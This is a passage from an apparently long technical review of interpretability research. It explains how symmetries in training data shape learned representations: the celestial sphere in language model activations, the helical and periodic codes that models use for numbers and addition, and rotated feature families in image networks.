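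How clearly the sphere appears depends heavily on the prompt. With general prompts such as "X was named after", it nearly vanished from the top eight components. The sphere also doesn't capture the models' most accurate knowledge of the sky. The models that could reason step by step gave the coordinates of most stars and other non-constellation objects to within one degree, including gpt-oss-120b, the model without a clear sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere does for a model and whether co-occurrence explains it.

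Storan and colleagues took up the question of co-occurrence. Many rotations take one star to another, because spinning the sky about a star leaves that star in place. Words therefore correspond to points on the sphere and no longer to single members of the group. In this case the theory gives spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. Degree 1 has three of them, the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*. Degree 2 has five, including $xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$, and degree $\ell$ has $2\ell + 1$. All harmonics of one degree share the eigenvalue

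$$c_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt,$$

where *t* is the cosine of the angle between two objects and $P_\ell$ is a Legendre polynomial, a standard function for each degree. Since $P_1(t) = t$, degree 1 is large when neighbouring objects co-occur more than opposite ones.

In the activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mostly degree 1, the next four were mostly degree 2, and degree 3 came next. The best-fitting three-dimensional part of the first four components matched the true positions with a cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. For degree 2, the cosines were 0.73 and 0.17. Five of the seven models showed the same order of degrees.

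The order matches the prediction better than the counts do, which should be three, five and seven. A direction that separates stars from constellations accounts for part of the mismatch. Angular separation alone explains about half the variation in Mistral's Gram matrix ($R^2$ = 0.49), so the rotational symmetry is only rough.

The degree-1 harmonics form a sphere, and the higher degrees add ripples to it, as the faster waves do to the ring of months. Storan and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they write that the shape is "not a sphere" but spherical harmonics.

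### Four star guides

The Mistral analysis starts from activations, so it cannot show that the sphere comes from text. To show that, Storan and colleagues needed writing in which objects close together in the sky appear close together on the page. They could not use general text such as text8, where the correlation between $M^\star$ and the cosine of the angle between two objects was only 0.01, partly because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually mean something else.

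They computed the same correlation for 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four where it was significantly positive (p < 0.05). These were observing guides and popular introductions published between 1866 and 1912, which together had 131,000 words and 39 objects that occurred often enough to count. The top three components of their co-occurrence table matched the true sphere with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. The kernel had a correlation of 0.95 with the one from Mistral's activations.

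The selection makes the match less impressive. A positive correlation with the cosine is nearly the same as a large $c_1$, so choosing books by this measure favours the ones that contain a sphere. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that any book with the structure would have to pass the test, but add that passing does not guarantee it. The shuffled comparison for the final result does not account for the selection. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since 24 books should yield about one false positive at this threshold, and all four had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Degree 2 provides a somewhat more independent check, but its match was weak, at 0.39, and 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.35.

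They attribute the gap between 0.55 and 0.92 to the books containing too little text. To test this, they treated the books' kernel as exact, simulated random word counts from it and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. At the books' actual size, most simulations gave cosines between 0.27 and 0.56, so the observed 0.55 is near the top of the range. With 32 to 64 times as much text, the simulated cosine reached Mistral's level. Noise could therefore account for the whole gap if the kernel is right, but the simulations can't test the kernel, which came from the selected books. Choosing the books by genre before computing any geometry, or selecting on half of each book and testing on the other half, would give stronger evidence.

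### Families of words without a cycle

Storan and colleagues accept that many word families have no such symmetry. In a hierarchy, for example, no transformation could sensibly exchange "organism" with "daisy". But Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a weaker symmetry in hierarchies. They used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". On average, co-occurrence falls as the number of links between two words grows. If it depended only on that number, swapping the two branches below any word would not change the co-occurrence table.

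Suppose a hierarchy of four words has flower and tree under "plant" and bird and fish under "animal". If we reuse the numbers from the seasons example, each word has 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word on its branch, and 0.2 with each of the two on the other branch. The contrast between plants and animals has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The first principal component therefore separates plants from animals, and the next two distinguish the words within each branch.

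Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from coarse to fine, holds for balanced binary trees of any depth if the kernel is positive and decreasing. They needed their own proof because the theorems of Storan and colleagues require that, for any two words, some transformation takes one to the other, and swapping branches never moves a word to another level. The symmetry of a tree therefore fixes less, and how the levels mix also depends on the kernel.

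To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled balanced trees of 15 words from WordNet. The leading directions of word embeddings matched the predicted ones much better than with shuffled labels. So did those of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. In the same co-occurrence model, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is also nearly at right angles to the general concept, a pattern that other researchers had explained by its usefulness to a language model.

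However, some of the symmetry comes from how the words were sampled. Nava and Wyart picked trees in which every word above the lowest level has exactly two branches of equal depth, and they left out words with several meanings among the candidates. Real hierarchies are lopsided. Swapping two branches preserves the links only if the branches have the same shape, so if "bird" has dozens of descendants and its neighbour has three, their branches can't be swapped this way.

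## Why do numbers get periodic codes, and do all networks learn them alike?

Whole numbers lie on an open line, as historical years do, so the theory so far predicts a gently rippled curve. Language models arrange numbers partly in this way, and their codes also contain waves with short periods of 2, 5 and 10, so 37 shares part of its code with 47 and 57. These periods match decimal notation and appear in every kind of network researchers have trained on ordinary text. But networks differ in whether a probe can recover a number's last digit from the code.

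### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360, each a single token, and recorded the activations after the first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost linearly with the number. A Fourier transform of the activations, which measures how strongly they repeat at each period, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

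They combined the line and the waves in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

$$h_a = C\,\Bigl[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Bigr]^\top$$

The matrix *C* places these nine functions in the network's activation space. A line with one circle would give an ordinary helix. Here four circles share the line, so each number has a position along the line and an angle on each circle, like the hands of four clocks. For 37, the period-10 hand is at 0.7 of a turn and the period-100 hand is at 0.37. The period-5 hand is at 0.4 because 37 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the period-2 hand is at one half because 37 is odd.

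To find *C*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the nine functions by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight functions matter. They chose the periods partly by judgment, including 100 because its wave was large and we count in tens. The peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, since a transform of 361 items has no frequency with a period of exactly 2.

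A formula can fit activations well and still miss what the network uses, so they also tested theirs by activation patching. For the problem 37 + 48, for example, they ran the model on 12 + 48, replaced the activation of 12 with the formula's value for 37, and measured how much the model's score for 85 rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J for the helix, the real activation, its nine leading principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms.

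| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than even the principal components on addition and subtraction but worse on three other tasks, so it leaves out some structure that those tasks need. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

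### Adding with clock hands

Clock hands make addition easy because adding numbers means adding angles. For 37 + 48, the period-10 hand moves 0.7 of a turn and then another 0.8. It ends at 1.5 turns, the same position as half a turn, so the last digit is 5. The period-100 hand ends at 0.85 of a turn, which points to 85. This reading can be off by a few numbers without changing the answer, because the period-10 hand gives the last digit.

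Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way, using the Clock algorithm, which researchers had already found in small networks trained on modular addition. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. At some layers, the nine functions of *a* + *b* reproduced the effect of the last position's activation better than 27 principal components did.

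The circuit is small. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads restored 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to solve 80% of the problems. These neurons' inputs vary periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, mostly at the four periods of the helix.

The central step is still missing. Adding two angles requires a product of their coordinates, as in

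$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes it. In Llama3.1-8B, which is much better at addition (98.0% correct, against 80.5%), the helix of the sum explained less of the result. They suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

They also asked why a model that represents numbers on a line would use clocks too. A straight line fits GPT-J's numbers from 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but the typical error is still about 1.6. For sums below 100, adding two positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. GPT-J's mistakes also fit the clock account, since 46% of its wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10.

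### Waves and digits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues had earlier found the waves in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL and other pretrained models, with peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to 99.7% accuracy on sums of numbers up to 260, then filtered waves out of particular components. Removing slow waves from the MLP outputs cut accuracy to 35.9%. The last digit usually stayed right, but the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The slow waves therefore supply the rough size of the answer and the fast ones its last digit.

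Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, described the code as one circle for each decimal digit position. For each position, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the point on a circle that represents the digit. On held-out numbers, the circles gave every digit correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they repeated this in bases from 2 to 14, bases other than 5 and 10 usually scored no more than 20%. A single circle for the whole number, with 2,000 steps, succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

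Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, which should favour a code based on digits. Llama's tokenizer gives every number up to 999 its own token, yet the circles still appear.

The units circle is identical to the helix's period-10 circle, and the tens circle is a coarse version of its period-100 circle. For example, 37 is at 108 degrees on the tens circle and 133 degrees on the period-100 circle. For any number, these two angles differ by less than 36 degrees. The helix and the digit circles are therefore similar for numbers below 100, and a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other.

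The evidence that models use the digit circles is weaker. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit's circle, so that flipping the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, and one close to it in about half. Moving the activation along a straight line gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The circles have some effect, but Levy and Geva say that other codes may exist alongside them.

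To find out where the waves come from, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the sums alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy, but its embeddings had no Fourier peaks and many of its wrong answers were off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained this way, but 100% when it was given frozen number embeddings from a model trained on text. The researchers concluded that models acquire the waves while learning to predict text.

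### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Translation symmetry alone does not explain why these periods stand out, because the kernel determines the sizes of the waves. With a smooth kernel like the one Karkada and colleagues fitted to years, slower waves are larger. Suppose the co-occurrence of numbers falls by a factor of *e* for every ten steps. On a very long line, the formula for the months' eigenvalues then gives 14.4 for period 100, 0.61 for period 11, 0.51 for period 10, 0.42 for period 9 and 0.05 for period 2. Period 10 does not stand out from its neighbours, and period 2 has the smallest eigenvalue.

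Decimal notation adds a second regularity, because 37 and 47 look alike on the page and often fill the same role. Suppose that the entry of $M^\star$ is higher by 0.01 for any two numbers between 0 and 999 with the same last digit. A wave with period 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 or 2 has the same value at all 100 numbers that share a last digit, so its eigenvalue grows by 100 × 0.01 = 1. All other waves average to zero over these numbers and gain nothing. The eigenvalue for period 10 rises from 0.51 to 1.51 and that for period 2 from 0.05 to 1.05, while periods 9 and 11 stay where they were. A tiny preference for a shared last digit is enough to produce peaks. (I.e., a preference far smaller than the one between neighbouring numbers.)

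The new kernel still depends only on the difference between two numbers, so the translation symmetry is intact and only the sizes of the waves have changed.

The simple bonus doesn't explain why Zhou and colleagues list no peak at period 3.33. Other regularities may. If numbers of the same parity also co-occur more often, only period 2 gets stronger. If numbers with the same remainder modulo 5 do, periods 5 and 2.5 get stronger. And if numbers ending in 7 co-occur more with numbers ending in 8 than with numbers ending in 2, period 10 gains more than period 3.33.

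### Peaks in every model

Fu and colleagues computed the spectrum of number embeddings in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models with other architectures such as Mamba, and in the classical word embeddings GloVe and fastText. All had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They found the same peaks without using a model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text and computing the spectrum of the counts. This is presumably because writers favour round numbers.

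For a controlled comparison, they trained models with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used Llama 3's tokenizer, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. They then fitted a linear probe (logistic regression) to classify the embeddings by last digit, and scored it on held-out numbers using Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. With ten equally common digits, a κ of 85 means about 87% accuracy.

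The probe reached 85 on a Transformer and 78 on a Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network. It did no better than guessing on an LSTM or on the raw counts, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's.

### A peak without a readable digit

Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. They group the *N* numbers by last digit and prove that Φ/*N*, where Φ is the total power at period 10 and its overtones (5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2), equals the variance of the ten group averages around the overall average. Power at period 10 therefore means that the averages differ between groups, such as numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. But a probe has to classify individual numbers, so its accuracy also depends on how widely the members of each group scatter.

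Their proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m,$$

where *r* is the remainder of *n* after division by the period and *m* is the number of complete periods below it. For the numbers 0 to 99 and period 10, *r* is the last digit and *m* is the tens digit. Set *A* = 1 and try two values of *B*:

- With *B* = 0.01, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3.00 and 3.09, and those ending in 4 lie between 4.00 and 4.09. Nine cuts along the line separate all ten digits perfectly.
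- With *B* = 20, the numbers ending in 3 lie at 3, 23, 43 and so on up to 183, with other digits in between. Along the line, the last digits run 0, 1, 2, … 9, 0, 1, 2, … ten times over.

Φ is 825 in both cases because the group averages differ by the same amounts. But a linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each class. Within a stretch, the classifier gets one number right in each full run of ten, and the nine cuts between stretches can add at most one correct number each. The best possible accuracy with *B* = 20 is (10 + 9)/100 = 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. With more numbers, the limit falls towards 10%.

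The theorem also has a converse, which says that the probe cannot beat guessing if Φ is zero. This is true of logistic regression, whose best weights are all zero when the groups have the same average, but some other linear classifiers can do slightly better than chance if the groups are lopsided.

The example with *B* = 20 has plenty of power at period 10 but no peak there, because the large steps between tens put even more power at neighbouring periods. For a cleaner example, suppose the embedding of each number from 0 to 999 is its last digit plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The power at period 10 is then about 2,600, compared with about 25 at frequencies unrelated to ten, but the best linear classifier gets only about 17% of the digits right. The peak is high because the Fourier transform sums a weak pattern over all thousand numbers, while the classifier has to predict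 each digit from a single embedding.

Real embeddings have a thousand or so dimensions, and a probe can look for the direction in which the groups separate best. Let *J* be the largest ratio, along any direction, of the variance between groups to the variance within them. If $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest variances within groups along any direction, then for ten groups

$$\frac{\Phi}{9N\,v_{\max}} \;\le\; J \;\le\; \frac{\Phi}{N\,v_{\min}}.$$

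In the LSTM, $v_{\max}$ is 8,569 times $v_{\min}$, so a given power at period 10 determines *J* only to within a factor of about 77,000. Its measured *J* was about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. The LSTM has the periodic pattern, but it lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit vary widely.

This result weakens any argument that infers a usable code from a peak in a spectrum. Zhou and colleagues have stronger evidence for their conclusions about addition, because they also showed that removing the periodic components reduced accuracy.

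### Which text teaches the last digit?

To find out what the Transformer learns from, Fu and colleagues changed the training text or limited what the network could see of it, and trained it again with the Muon optimizer. The peaks survived every change. The probe's score did not:

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
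| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| At most 8 numbers within view of each other | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| One number at a time | 45.0 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

Unigram Replace swaps each number in the text for one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same. A number then carries no information about its surroundings. The word embedding theory predicts no peaks here, because a number's frequency cancels out of $M^\star$ and all numbers get identical rows. The Transformer has peaks anyway, probably because it uses the same table of vectors to read and predict tokens. The vector for 70 must then reflect that 70 is more common than 71. One direction is enough to store this, and it does not separate numbers that are about equally common, such as 71 and 73.

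Swap Numbers keeps the text in place and fills its number slots with runs of numbers from other documents. This preserves sequences such as 1, 2, 3 but breaks the link between each number and the words around it, and κ falls to 28.8. Allowing only one number within view keeps the surrounding words but removes the interaction between numbers, and κ is 45.0. Neither the surrounding words nor the other numbers alone bring κ near 85.4, so the Transformer combines them.

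Even a context of two adjacent tokens gives 40.6. Ordinal endings may be part of the reason, since 21, 31 and 41 all come before "st" and 22, 32 and 42 before "nd".

Word2vec, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, reached 29.3, and a factorisation of the PMI table (with its negative entries set to zero) reached 27.1. Both scored lower than the Transformer that never saw two numbers together. So counts of which words occur near each other contain information about a number's last digit, but a network that predicts the next token extracts more of it.

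Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on Unigram Replace. They take this as a sign that a readable code helps with arithmetic. They may be right, but Unigram Replace also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, such as their order.

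### Architecture and optimizer

Next they kept the text fixed and varied the network and the optimizer. Mamba-2 is another recent recurrent network, and AdamW is the variant of Adam used to train most language models.

| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near chance |

Muon makes the last digit more readable than AdamW does in the Transformer and the Gated DeltaNet, but slightly less readable in Mamba-2. In the Muon runs, AdamW still trained the embedding table, and Muon trained only the weight matrices of the layers above. Muon therefore changed the geometry of the embeddings indirectly, through the rest of the network.

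The LSTM was trained only with AdamW, so it should be compared with 72.1, not 85.4, but the gap is still very large. Using 4 layers instead of 12 did not help. Adding residual connections did. These add a layer's input to its output, so the embedding can pass straight through to later layers. They raised the LSTM's κ to 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling odd from even, and reduced the ratio of $v_{\max}$ to $v_{\min}$ from 8,569 to 1,048.

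Fu and colleagues call this surprising and don't offer a mechanism. The other three architectures all have residual connections, which may explain part of the gap between them and the LSTM. The connections cannot explain all of it, since 39 is still far below 70.

### Learning numbers from sums alone

Networks can learn periodic codes from arithmetic as well as from text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch only on addition, with two random starting points for each optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits, both Muon and AdamW produced sharp peaks at the expected periods, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, the peaks depended on the optimizer and the starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. AdamW learned to add new pairs from one starting point but not from the other.

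The tokenizer accounts for the difference. It cuts 123456789 into the tokens 123, 456 and 789, and each token of the answer obeys

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000.$$

If the last tokens of two numbers are 789 and 345, the last token of their sum is 134, with 1 to carry. The network must learn addition that wraps round at 1,000, and waves whose periods divide 1,000, such as 10, suit such addition. If the sums have only three digits, they never wrap round. The training examples would look the same if the wrap came at 1,111, so they don't favour a period of 10.

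A direct test supports this. Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit sums with two tokenizers, and the periodic code appeared with the one that splits numbers into groups of three digits but not with the one that makes most six-digit numbers single tokens. Tokenization may also explain why Zhou and colleagues earlier found no periodic code in models trained only on sums, since those sums were all single tokens. Training on text can produce the periodic code but isn't necessary for it.

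Fu and colleagues then wrote the six-digit sums in bases 10, 15 and 16. In base 10, probes again recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they perfectly recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes performed at chance.

The proposed explanation for the failure in base 16 is the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5 because 2 and 5 share no factor, and addition modulo 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Addition modulo 16 does not split because 16 is a power of 2. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single base that fails. For tokens of three decimal digits, the theorem would also lead us to expect the factors 8 and 125 of 1,000, but the network favours 2 and 5. The idea could be tested with base 9, which should fail, and base 12, which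 should produce remainders modulo 3 and 4.

### What the notation settles and what it leaves open

The way people write numbers determines which periods appear. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all the architectures they trained on text, with all the optimizers they used, and changing the base in the arithmetic task changes the periods. These peaks alone don't ensure that a linear function can read a number's last digit. That also requires text that links numbers to words and to each other, and an architecture that can use those links. The optimizer affects how well a linear function can read the digit.

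The differences between architectures in the smaller experiments may shrink with greater size and more training. Fu and colleagues probed eight publicly available models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, including two from the Mamba family, and found κ above 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The eight did not include a large LSTM.

Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 depend on more than the last digit, and their κ is at chance in GPT-2. Llama-3-8B reaches 99.8 for modulo 3 but stays at chance for modulo 7. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the eight, reaches 98.8 for modulo 3, 84.4 for modulo 7 and 92.0 for modulo 9. Decimal notation doesn't favour a period of 7, so these codes must have another source. They may come from arithmetic in the training text, but nobody has shown this.

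The training procedure can change how a model represents digits, even when the task stays the same. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to multiply. After ordinary fine-tuning, the digits' representations show no obvious pattern. After training with implicit chain-of-thought, they form a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. The periods in this structure are again 2, 5 and 10.

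Representations of months and weekdays may also show a visible wave without providing a readable code, and Fu and colleagues suggest testing for this. A table with one vector per month has no scatter within each month. In a language model, however, each mention of "March" produces a different activation, and a ring drawn through the averages doesn't show how far individual mentions fall from it.

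## Why do image networks learn rotated and mirrored copies of one feature?

The symmetries so far belonged to words, and they appeared as rings, saddles and spheres in the arrangement of the words' vectors. Photographs have symmetries too, since a mirrored photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. In an image network, such a symmetry often appears as several units that detect the same pattern in different orientations, sizes or colours. Explaining these feature families requires both symmetry and some facts about the network and its task.

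### Families in InceptionV1

Besides the ten curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found rotated families of edge detectors, line detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely patterned region meets a smooth one. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, a line after half a turn and a hatched texture after a quarter turn, so the families of line and hatch detectors cover a smaller range of angles.

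Other families vary in colour or size. Some units respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and versions for different hues appear up to the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors range from small ones in early layers to large ones in later layers. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. These two kinds of variation overlap, since swapping the colours of a detector for green on the left and purple on the right gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees.

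In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs become common. InceptionV1 has detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, and separate detectors for a person to the left of an animal and a person to the right. Some families of detectors, such as the short-snouted and long-snouted versions of one dog-head detector, aren't related by any simple transformation of the image. Olah and colleagues identified the families by inspecting units, mostly in InceptionV1, but they report some equivariance in every network they have studied that was trained on natural images.

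### Weights that rotate

The units in a family differ in orientation because their incoming weights do. High-low frequency detectors are a simple case. Each detector takes input from two combinations of units in the previous layer, one for fine texture and one for smooth regions, and neither combination depends on orientation.

We can reduce this to the four positions above, right of, below and left of a point. Let *d* be +1 at a position with fine texture, −1 at a smooth one, and 0 in between. The "up" detector computes $d_{\text{above}} - d_{\text{below}}$, the "right" detector computes $d_{\text{right}} - d_{\text{left}}$, and so on, with a ReLU to remove negative values. Each detector has the previous one's weights, turned 90 degrees clockwise. If the picture has fine texture above and a smooth region below, the four detectors (up, right, down, left) give 2, 0, 0, 0. Turning the picture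 90 degrees clockwise gives 0, 2, 0, 0. As with the ten curve detectors, the same numbers move one place along the list.

The reverse pattern combines a family of rotated copies into a unit whose response does not depend on orientation. For example, a unit that detects a green spot surrounded by purple adds up colour contrast detectors around the spot, using at each position the detector whose green side faces the centre. Rotating the image reorders the terms of this sum but does not change the total.

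When one family feeds another, the weights depend on the angle between the two units. Each late curve detector receives positive weights from early curve detectors of its own orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. In general,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

for every rotation *T* that takes one family member to another. If we ignore how the weights vary over the image, the table of connections between two such families is circulant, like the co-occurrence table of the months. Olah and colleagues chose the units in their illustrations for clean weights and even spacing, so other circuits are probably messier.

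Some architectures, called group-equivariant networks, enforce this equation by design. An ordinary convolutional layer shares one filter (a small grid of weights) among all positions in the image, and these networks extend the sharing to other transformations, such as rotation. Olah and colleagues trained one loosely modelled on InceptionV1, forcing half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors, fur detectors and "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. They judged the match by visual resemblance, and the network's accuracy was very poor because they didn't try to tune it. The experiment supports their reading of InceptionV1's units as rotated copies of one template, but it doesn't explain why an unconstrained network learns the copies.

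### Solutions come in symmetric sets

Let *A* stand for all the weights of a network $\Phi_A$ that classifies images, and let *gA* be the same weights with every filter turned by 90 degrees. The turned network gives a turned image the same answer that the original network gives the original image, so $\Phi_{gA}(gx) = \Phi_A(x)$. Suppose also that turned images are as common in the data as upright ones and have the same labels *y*. Then the average loss is the same for both sets of weights:

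$$R(gA) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\Phi_{gA}(x), y) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\Phi_A(g^{-1}x), y) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\Phi_A(x), y) = R(A).$$

The second step uses the symmetry of the architecture, and the third uses the symmetry of the data. Every solution therefore has equally good turned counterparts. Turning both the starting network and the training images also turns the whole path that training follows. If the random starting weights are as likely to be *gA* as *A*, training is as likely to end at a solution as at its turned counterpart.

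The optimizer is less of a problem here than it was when Singh rotated the factors of a matrix product, because a quarter turn or a reflection only rearranges the filter's weights, and Adam applies the same update rule to every weight.

Architectures are often slightly asymmetric. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, point out that layers that skip every second position start at the left edge of the image and, if the width is even, stop short of the right edge. When they mirrored all the filters of one ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. The accuracy would have stayed the same if the architecture and test set had been perfectly symmetric.

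A set of solutions can be symmetric even if none of the solutions in it is. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, *l* and *r*, each 0 or 1, and all four pictures are equally common. The network should output 1 if exactly one pixel is 1 and 0 otherwise, so mirroring the picture never changes the correct output. Suppose the network is a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 l + w_2 r)$.

- The best unit with equal weights has $w_1 = w_2 = 1/3$, and its squared errors over the four pictures add up to 1.33.
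- The unit with weights (1, −1) gets every picture right except the one with only the right pixel lit, so its total error is 1. No single unit does better.
- Its mirror image, with weights (−1, 1), has the same error and misses the opposite picture.

A one-unit network does best by favoring either the left or the right pixel. If we train many such networks from random starts, about half should favor each pixel, so the average of their outputs stays the same when the two pixels are swapped.

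Gerken and Kessel showed that averages of infinitely wide networks become equivariant even though the individual networks do not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this result to networks of any size. The proof assumes that training adds randomly transformed copies of the images, that the starting weights have a symmetric distribution, and that the architecture allows the transformed weights. The average over all possible training runs is then exactly equivariant at every moment of training.

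The experiments used ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits in four random orientations. Some ensembles had filters whose shape stays the same after a quarter turn. Others had filters with extra weights in corners that a quarter turn moves to positions where the filter can't have weights. The score is how many of a test image's four orientations get the same prediction as the upright one.

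| Filter shape | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric, symmetric starting weights | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric, ordinary starting weights | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The photographs are a harder test because the networks never trained on photographs. The rows are in the order the theorem would lead us to expect, but the asymmetric ensembles come closer to invariance than the theorem can explain. Ensembles that started from an asymmetric distribution also seemed to become more equivariant during training, though nobody has proved that they should.

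### From one copy to a family

Two units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) solve the two-pixel problem, because the sum of their outputs is right for all four pictures. Once the first unit has learned its weights, the only remaining error comes from the picture that unit gets wrong, and reducing this error pushes the second unit towards the mirrored weights.

Besides symmetry, a family of rotated copies requires enough units and a task that needs every orientation. Curves in photographs occur at all angles, and each curve detector covers a limited range, so a network that needs to detect curves has to spread several detectors around the full turn. A wide layer has many units with random initial orientations, so it is more likely that some unit starts near each angle.

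The copies need not be exact. In the two-pixel problem, the weights (1, −1) and (−3, 1) also give zero error, because they produce the same outputs as exact copies on all four pictures. The difference matters only for new pictures, such as one with brightness 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The network outputs 1 for that picture and 0 for its mirror image. This may be one reason real families contain a unit with slightly different wiring.

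A network trained on symmetric data doesn't always need rotated and mirrored copies of a feature. Bökman and Kahl describe an image classification task in which important features occur in several orientations in every image. A network can therefore classify every image and its transformed copies correctly while recognising each feature in only one orientation. In a small network, using units to recognise the other orientations can reduce accuracy.

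### Why the symmetry acts by swapping units

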